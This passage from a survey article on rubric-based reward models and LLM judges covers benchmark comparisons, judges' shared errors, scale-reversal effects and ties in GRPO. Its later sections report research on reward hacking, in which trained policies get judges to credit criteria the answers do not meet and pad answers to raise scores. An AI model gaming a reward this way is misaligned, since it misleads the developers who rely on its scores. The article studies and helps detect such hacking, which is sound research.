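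Judging in several steps also takes a lot of computing power. Skill-RM needed 16 processors to produce the rewards, twice as many as the training used. Chen and colleagues list this among the system's limits and suggest stopping early on easy cases and reusing evidence. They also note that people must still curate the skills, and that they have not tested Skill-RM on images, long agent tasks or highly subjective preferences.

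### Writing criteria for each pair

OpenRS, the system described in *Open Rubric System*, moves the final calculation out of the judge. The judge first lists how two answers differ, then writes criteria about those differences. It gives each criterion a weight $w_k$ and a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). A program then calculates the result:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

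Suppose the judge gives the price a weight of 5 and the last line a weight of 3, and scores A at 2 on the price and −2 on the last line. The weighted average is $(10-6)/8 = 0.5$, so A wins. Swapping the weights gives −0.5, so B wins. A developer can see the trade-off and recalculate it, which isn't possible with Skill-RM's free-form decision. But the judge still chooses the weights, and can choose different ones for every pair.

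These choices follow a "meta-rubric", a written guide to producing criteria that sets out the priorities and the faults that are never acceptable. A search program adds, deletes and rewrites the guide's items, and keeps the versions that lead the judge to verdicts that best match about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. Specialists can then study the errors and extend the guide for a particular field. The judge itself isn't trained, but the human labels still influence, through the guide, how it weighs criteria, and people can read and edit that guide.

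OpenRS handles mechanical checks separately, either as gates or as extra terms in the reward. If a developer made the last line a gate, A would fail even though its price is right. During training, OpenRS saves time by comparing one randomly chosen answer in each group with the others, so a group of eight needs seven comparisons instead of 28.

In Chen and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.5-27B, OpenRS scored 84.0 on RewardBench 2, 87.5 on RM-Bench and 93.1 on JudgeBench. It beat Skill-RM on JudgeBench by 11 points, and by 3.4 points when Skill-RM had the same item-specific material as OpenRS, taken from OpenRS's public files. Skill-RM has a higher overall average, 89.1 to 88.2, because of its results on the other two benchmarks.

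Access to references and constraints makes comparisons with other reward models uneven. JudgeBench's examination problems are much easier to judge with evidence about the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore report these results separately, and argue that developers often have references and constraints during training. That is a good reason to build a system that can use them, but the fair comparison is with other judges that also have them.

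### Rubrics that models write themselves

Many systems avoid manual curation by having a language model write a rubric for each prompt, but this can make judging less accurate. When Yue and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write a rubric from the prompt alone and then judge with it, its average on five domains of RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0 to 50.6. Almost 90% of that drop came from Safety, where accuracy fell from 69.6% to 41.1%. Accuracy on precise instructions rose by almost five points. Safety accuracy probably fell because the rubrics listed what a helpful answer should contain, which counts against a proper refusal. Yue and colleagues attribute the drop to generating the rubric without the answers, so that it could miss the difference that mattered between them.

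Other systems use preference labels to improve the rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (2025) generates rubrics at scale and requires them to be consistent with the recorded preferences. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) extracts general criteria from as few as 70 labelled samples and organizes them into a hierarchy, without training a model. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-32B with such a rubric averaged 83.8, about the same as the newer Qwen3.5-27B without one.

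In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a large model first assesses the chosen and rejected answers on the relevant qualities, quoting the passage behind each judgment, and then writes a short rubric that explains the difference. The team keeps the rubric only if a judge using it picks the labelled winner. Using rubrics from a model trained on 3,000 such examples, an 8-billion-parameter judge with no further training averaged 85.8 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 85.2 for a generative reward model of the same size without rubrics. The rubric-based judge did better on RMB's helpfulness items (85.3 against 76.9) and on the RM-Bench comparisons where style favours the wrong answer (81.1 against 76.1), but worse on RMB's harmlessness items (76.3 against 82.2).

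RUBRIC-ARROW, by Jiang and colleagues, alternates between training the rubric writer and training the judge. After a short warm-up on existing rubrics and another model's verdicts, the training uses only preference labels. While the writer is fixed, the judge scores each answer several times. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward if it is above the other answer's average, and a score for the rejected answer earns one if it is below the preferred answer's average. While the judge is fixed, a rubric earns a reward if the preferred answer scores higher under it, minus a penalty for length and repetition.

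This raised the average on ten test sets from 69.3 after the warm-up alone to 73.1. The reward model built with OpenRubrics scored 70.1 and took almost four times as long to judge 100 items. GRPO with RUBRIC-ARROW also raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average on instruction-following and general-chat tests from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.0 when trained with a Skywork reward model.

All these methods judge a rubric by whether it leads to the recorded winner. If a hurried annotator preferred B in the coat problem, a rubric that rewards the last line and ignores the price would pass. In RUBRIC-ARROW's training, the judge can mark a criterion wrongly and still earn the full reward if the totals come out in the right order. R-Align found a similar problem with written reasons, which can be faulty even when the choice is correct. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which applies the approach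 to generated images, calls its own version of the check "a weak safeguard", although its rubrics raised agreement with human choices by 1.7 to 6.3 points.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues strengthens the concern. They randomly deleted items from the rubrics in an existing training set and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy, about 95.7%, changed by at most 0.42 points. They take this as evidence that many of the items were redundant. But we would expect the same result if the model largely judged the answers without using the rubric, and overall accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations.

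### Searching for a reusable evaluation skill

Eval-Skill, the method in *Beyond Rubrics*, writes one skill for a whole domain instead of a rubric for each prompt. A strong model studies the judge's attempts on 100 labelled cases and proposes five workflows, or step-by-step ways of comparing answers. The method keeps the two that work best on those cases and merges them into a third. It then adds principles to each, such as what to do when an answer contains an invented fact. Finally, it tries several ways of merging them and selects the most accurate version.

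The search takes one or two hours on one or two processors. The skill then goes into the judge's prompt, and the judge doesn't need to call tools or open documents. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average on RewardBench 2 from 57.0 to 70.5 and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3 to 86.8. It also added nine points to Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on, so extra reasoning can't explain the whole gain.

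However, the 100 cases come from the same benchmark as the test items. Even though the test items are different, the skill can still learn that benchmark's conventions, such as when its builders prefer a refusal. The transfer results support this concern, since a skill developed on RewardBench 2's Focus items lowered accuracy on its Factuality items by 21 points. Yue and colleagues plausibly interpret this drop as evidence that each domain has its own priorities. If so, a developer would need labelled cases that reflect their own users' priorities.

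They also compared Eval-Skill with Skill-RM, taking Skill-RM's figures from its paper. Both teams used Qwen3.5-27B.

| Benchmark | Plain judge, Skill-RM's tests | Skill-RM | Plain judge, Eval-Skill's tests | Eval-Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 90.0 |
| RM-Bench | 89.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
| JudgeBench | 80.8 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 90.7 |

Eval-Skill scored higher on all three benchmarks, but it had labelled cases from each and Skill-RM did not. Yue and colleagues also left out the Ties items and counted results differently. On JudgeBench, the same plain judge scored 4.2 points higher in their tests than in Chen and colleagues' tests. That difference is larger than the 1.3 points Skill-RM added there. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the differences in protocol, and that they have not tried Eval-Skill for scoring single answers or for reinforcement learning.

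### Whether higher scores show better weighing

These systems are meant to weigh different kinds of evidence properly, but the benchmarks mostly used to compare them barely test this. RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench supply no criteria or weights, and they contain few pairs like the two coat answers, where each answer is better in one respect. A system can therefore score well by finding the fault in the wrong answer, without weighing one criterion against another.

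The results for a scalar reward model illustrate this. The second column shows the average on those three benchmarks, and the third shows the rank correlation on IF-RewardBench, which derives its preferences from marks on each constraint.

| Judge | Average on three benchmarks | IF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 85.6 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, plain | 83.9 | 0.411 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 86.2 | 0.524 |

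The Skywork model outputs one number, with no tools, rubric or record of evidence, yet it comes within 0.6 points of Skill-RM on the usual benchmarks. On IF-RewardBench, Skill-RM scores far higher than the Skywork model and well above the plain judge. This result is better evidence that separate checks help, although Skill-RM used its instruction-following skill there instead of the general one. Skill-RM still scored lower than Gemini-3-Flash when the constraints were in a system prompt (0.413 against 0.489).

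Even IF-RewardBench doesn't test how judges weigh criteria against each other, because it records a preference only when one answer is at least as good on every constraint. HealthBench comes closer, since its physicians' rubrics assign points to each criterion. Yue and colleagues used those points to label pairs of answers, then hid the rubrics from the judges. Eval-Skill raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these pairs only from 53.5% to 54.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved more, from 53.0% to 58.4%, but that is less than a third of its gain on RewardBench 2. The researchers attribute the small gains to the medical knowledge required and to the similarity of the answers, which all came from one model. Either could explain the small gains even if the judges weigh criteria well.

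A more direct test would keep the answers and the evidence fixed and change only the aggregation rule. The judge should choose A if the rule disqualifies answers with a wrong price, and switch to B if it disqualifies answers with a missing last line. The correct choice follows from the rule, so the test would need no new preference labels.

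## How far judgments on single criteria can be trusted

Changing the aggregation rule for the two coat answers is a fair test only if the judgments on the price and the last line are right. The case for separate criteria also depends on judging each criterion correctly. No aggregation rule can correct the total if the rubric leaves out a criterion or the judge misapplies one. Averaging partly cancels random mistakes on single criteria, but shared mistakes add up, and a policy in training can learn to write answers that trigger them.

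### Missing criteria

In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) compared machine-written criteria with criteria written by lawyers. Their tasks come from Harvey LAB, an open collection of realistic legal work in which each task has source documents and a rubric by experienced lawyers. They developed their method on 16 due-diligence tasks and tested it on four others, whose rubrics have 58 to 73 criteria. One criterion requires the summary to state a total contract value of $43.2 million.

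A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, searched the documents in several ways. One search went through the contracts provision by provision, another followed each company or person across documents, and a third started from stated facts. Together the searches produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which covered 87.6% of the lawyers' criteria, compared with about 80% for a single request to the same model. In the ablations, each new kind of search added 6 to 10 points of coverage, while more candidates from the existing searches added at most 1.5.

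A rubric with 400 criteria is too long for most uses, so the researchers also ranked the candidates to select which to keep. They ranked each candidate by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, assuming that a requirement that recurs often probably matters. For comparison, they built a second ranking that used the lawyers' rubric to pick whichever candidate covered the most new criteria.

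| Candidates kept | Coverage, ranked by similarity | Coverage, ranked with the lawyers' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that choosing criteria is a bigger obstacle than generating them. That is true of their method, but ranking by similarity tends to select several versions of the same requirement. If each requirement in the pool had three matching candidates, 60 candidates drawn at random would also cover about 35% of the requirements. A better selector might therefore close much of the gap, although two selectors based on language models filtered the pool less well than the similarity score did.

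The lawyers wrote the reference rubrics, but GPT-5.6 Sol decided which candidates matched them, and nobody checked its decisions. False matches would raise every coverage figure, and they would help the second ranking most because it selects for matches. With only four test tasks, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The danger for a reward model is clearer, because the score does not show when a criterion is missing. The judge can mark all 60 listed criteria correctly and still give full marks to a memo that misses something important.

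### Judges that share their mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests how well judges apply criteria, using 5,003 judgments with human labels on material such as chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. Two of the judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The others are language models from their makers' cheaper tiers. They cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but were significantly more accurate than either one in at most six of 27 comparisons.

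On all seven sets of graded criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2's ratings, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges in the group that included Jev, and 0.31 between those judges and people. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Because the judges shared so many errors, combining them helped little. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of the cheaper language models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, and taking the median of several judges' verdicts brought no significant gain.

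Some of these errors are debatable. On the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items that the raters had disagreed about. Jev and the language models were also stricter than people. Human raters put 36.3% of the essay judgments in the top two of five levels, while none of these judges put more than 4.2% there. The raters may have followed conventions that the judges' criteria didn't mention, in which case better wording or sample essays might help. But the Decider read the same wording and matched the human labels 51.0% of the time, about as often as the raters matched one another, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the strictness.

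In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in seven languages, including English and Yoruba. For each of 2,205 pairs of answers, an annotator picked the better one or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and gave a reason each time. The best of twelve judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro, matched 68.8% of these choices. Always giving the most common label for each criterion and language would have matched 66.0%.

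Many of the judges' errors involved ties. Annotators declared a tie on 94.6% of safety judgments and 72.4% of truthfulness judgments, but the judges often picked a winner. On Yoruba safety, three judges were right only 6% of the time. If a rubric gives safety a high weight and a judge wrongly rates one of two harmless answers as safer, that error may decide which answer wins.

Other biases varied by criterion. Judges chose the longer answer 4.7 percentage points more often than annotators did, but the gap was 6.5 points for naturalness and only 1.4 for relevance. Judges also often favoured answers from related models, especially on naturalness and overall quality. The five best judges all gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons.

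A judge's reasons did not reveal these errors. People who read only the reasons for a wrong verdict could identify that verdict 87% of the time, so the reasons usually supported the mistake coherently. The opposite problem is spurious correctness, where the choice is right but the reasons are bad.

PRIMEAPE's labels come from humans, but only one annotator made each label, with a second person reviewing the work, so Mikhailov and colleagues couldn't measure how often annotators agree. The rate of ties on naturalness ranges from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French. Differences this large suggest that annotators applied different standards for declaring a tie, which a judge can't learn from the prompt.

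### Scales that run backwards

Many judges rate answers on each criterion using a numerical scale, and how the scale is numbered can affect the rating. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave judges the same rubric twice, once with 5 as the best score and once with 1 as the best. They then converted the reversed scores back, so that a 2 became a 4. If a judge relied only on the descriptions of the levels, its two ratings would match after this conversion.

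Judges don't always repeat their own scores even when nothing changes, so the researchers also ran the normal rubric a second time and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where each $A$ is the share of scores that match those from the first run. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B matched its first scores 97.7% of the time when the rubric stayed the same, but 80.8% when the scale ran backwards. GPT-5.4 did about as well on the reversed scale, at 81.9%, but repeated itself only 86.2% of the time, so reversal cost it about four points rather than 17. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than two points in 30.

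Developers seldom use reversed scales, and an unfamiliar scale might cause errors that the normal one doesn't. Averaging the scores from both directions gives some evidence against this explanation. The averages agreed with human ratings slightly better than the normal scores did in 13 of 14 cases, so the reversed scores contained useful information. However, averaging any two scores also reduces noise and breaks ties. The method also requires scoring everything twice.

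On the summaries, six of the seven judges had their smallest drop on consistency, meaning whether the source text supports the summary. Drops were larger on coherence and relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against something outside the answer, but they acknowledge exceptions. On another benchmark, safety was among the worst affected capabilities even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

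### True or false, or a score from 0 to 10

A true-or-false verdict might be safer because it has no scale to reverse. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is also better for training. In their standard format, the judge considers one criterion per call, writes a critique and then answers true or false. They changed one feature of this format at a time and trained two small policies with GRPO, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They evaluated each combination of policy and judge on four sets of medical or scientific questions, giving 16 comparisons per change.

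Accuracy was measured against the majority vote of three stronger models, or against their average score when the judge gave ratings. The table shows how often each change improved on the standard format.

| Change | Better policy | More accurate judgments | Fewer ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each criterion from 0 to 10 | 10 of 16 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Give the verdict before the critique | 12 of 16 | At least 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
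| Judge all criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | At most 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Ratings produced better policies than true-or-false verdicts more often than not, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute this to fewer ties. With four equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only five different totals, while ratings from 0 to 10 allow 41. In their example, six of eight answers to one prompt receive a reward of 0.8, and the other two receive 0.6 and 0. This leaves 15 of the 28 pairs of answers tied, a rate of 53.6%.

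GRPO would give each of those six answers the same advantage, about 0.47. Training would steer the policy away from the worst answer but would not teach it which of the six is best. If all eight answers were tied, the reward variance would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Ratings reduced the number of tied pairs in all eight settings and the number of fully tied groups in seven.

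Ratings gave better policies in ten of 16 comparisons, but this could be due to chance, since a fair coin would come up heads at least ten times in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. Most of the advantage came from the larger judge, whose ratings gave better policies in seven of eight comparisons, compared with three of eight for the smaller judge. The larger judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four of its settings. But the accuracy measure counts a rating one point off as 90% right, whereas it counts a true-or-false verdict as either right or wrong.

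Ties also can't explain the effect of the order of verdict and critique. With the smaller judge, giving the verdict first produced more ties in all four settings but better policies in all eight comparisons. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty critique and then reach the wrong verdict because of it. Critiques written after the verdict also supported it more consistently, but PRIMEAPE shows that a judge can consistently defend a wrong verdict.

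Judging every criterion in one call saves money, but it made the smaller judge too lenient, especially on criteria at the start and in the middle of the list. On science questions, its tie rate for one policy rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and a third of the groups received identical rewards. The larger judge was much less affected.

Developers can't assume that judging one criterion per call is always more accurate. In PRIMEAPE, separate calls made almost no difference when judges gave only verdicts, but lowered average macro-F1 by three points when judges also gave reasons. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to each answer and to ties. Seeing all five of PRIMEAPE's broad criteria together may help a judge distinguish them, whereas the rubrics in the training experiments contained narrower criteria written for each question.

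Judges were also useful without training. Using a rubric to pick the best of four answers raised the average grade by 7.8 points over a single answer, and picking the best of 40 raised it by 17.2 points. One round of feedback from the judge raised grades in all eight settings. Using the judge to choose between unfinished answers was less reliable and often made a Llama policy's science answers worse.

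No people judged the answers in these comparisons. GPT-OSS-120B was one of three models that supplied the correct verdicts, and it also checked whether critiques matched verdicts and graded the final answers. GPT-OSS-20B, the larger judge, belongs to the same family. The experiments therefore show which formats produce answers that GPT-OSS-120B scores highly on a rubric, and people might rank some of those answers differently.

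Xie and colleagues found a similar mismatch between accuracy and training results when they varied the size of the model whose internal state their probe reads. For each model size, the table shows how well the probe matched GPT-4o's judgments on single criteria and the rubric score of a policy trained with that probe.

| Size of the judge's model | Agreement on criteria (macro-F1) | Policy's score after training |
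|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The two largest probes were the most accurate, but training with them produced worse policies than training with the 1.7B probe. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored too many answers near the limit of the scale, leaving GRPO little difference between scores to learn from.

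How a developer obtains a model's judgment can matter more than the model's size. The 1.7B model scored only 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts as text, so its internal state contained far more useful information than its written verdicts. GPT-4o supplied both the probes' training labels and the final grades, which gives the probes an advantage. But in a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions.

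### Policies that learn to satisfy the rubric

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can also fall during training, because the policy starts to write different answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why errors among the best answers do the most harm. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

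where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, the answers that were in the top tenth make up 63% of what the policy writes, and those from the bottom half make up less than 1%. A judge that confuses bad answers with terrible ones does little harm, but one that confuses excellent answers with good ones misdirects most of the training.

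Rubrics are weak at telling good answers apart. When GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric from the prompt alone, the answer with the higher total was the one GPT-4.1 preferred in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model, but in only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50% because good answers often meet the same criteria and tie, and the researchers counted ties as errors.

To fix this, they have GPT-4.1 compare the two highest-scoring answers and add a criterion that separates them. For a patient with serious symptoms, for instance, it added that the answer must say an urgent scan is needed to confirm the diagnosis. Repeating this with four pairs of strong answers raised accuracy on the stronger model's answers to 49.2%. In medicine, a version that used more varied answers raised the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent from 21.7% to 34.4%. Its policy also improved for longer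 before its results began to fall.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so the win rates mainly show that better rubrics captured more of GPT-4.1's own preferences. The researchers used the same model for both roles to avoid a mismatch between the rubric writer and the final judge. The policy's score also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, which is more independent evidence because physicians wrote the criteria.

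*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a policy can exploit a rubric. It can learn to write answers that the judge wrongly credits, or it can actually meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

To measure wrong credit, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models from different companies check the judge's work. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit:

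$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not at the last check, and $J$ is 1 if all three stronger models reject that credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training, so by the end all three models rejected most of the policy's new credit. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

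The errors fell into three groups of similar size, whichever judge made them. The examples here apply the groups to the paracetamol question.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the daily limit and the gap between doses, and the answer gives only the limit |
| Credits something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The criterion asks for an overdose warning, and the answer only gives the limit |
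| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion asks about liver damage, and the answer mentions "side effects" |

A better judge did not solve the second problem. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained answers were 1.07 points better on completeness, but 0.85 worse on factual correctness, 1.10 worse on relevance and 2.91 worse on conciseness.

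Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something. This is a likely reason for the decline, because a policy can raise its score by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. They point out that this is a correlation and that they haven't tested whether adding penalties would prevent the decline.

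Models also supplied the reference judgments here. The researchers compared the three models' judgments on single criteria with those of medical and science experts, and found that the models agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other. This check supports the exploitation rates more than the overall preferences, which it didn't cover. But language-model judges usually favour long answers, and these judges preferred the shorter ones, so their best-known bias doesn't explain the result.

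The human preference for Xie and colleagues' trained policy is consistent with this finding. Their policy started from a base model with no instruction training, so its answers could improve a lot by becoming fuller. Mahmoud and colleagues started with a model that already followed instructions, so adding material could easily make its answers worse.

### Whether criterion errors are easier to correct

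Defenders of rubrics can accept all these failures and argue that separate criteria make them easier to repair, because a single overall score doesn't show which repair is needed. If a judge often gives credit when an answer meets only half of a compound criterion, a developer can split the criterion in two. If a rubric only rewards additions, the developer can add penalties for false or irrelevant material.

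Several methods now automate such repairs. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects in the rubric before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise the criteria during training, but preserves what the original rubric was meant to require. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. It also tracks the share of criteria that the training judge credits but a stronger judge rejects, though it cautions that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

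Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap should narrow during training as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three stronger models' scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising after that peak, so it did not show when to stop training.

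Developers can find errors in a single score, and the defence goes too far if it says they can't. RM-Bench exposed reward models' preference for long, formatted answers by changing only the style, and ArmoRM's builders corrected its scores for length. Such tests work when someone already suspects a bias and can vary the feature that triggers it. Separate judgments also help locate errors that nobody anticipated, such as the 53,000 wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted into groups.

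However, checking the listed criteria one by one will not reveal a criterion missing from the list. Mahmoud and colleagues detected the decline in quality by comparing whole answers without the rubric, and *Chasing the Tail* finds new criteria in much the same way. Developers who use rubrics therefore still need some overall judgments.

They also need people to make some of those judgments, because a panel of language models can't reveal an error that all its members make. Xie and colleagues reviewed 600 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 90.9% of them by weight. Most of the disagreements concerned completeness, specificity and clarity rather than facts or firm constraints, so a developer with a small budget for human labels could spend most of it on those three kinds of criteria.
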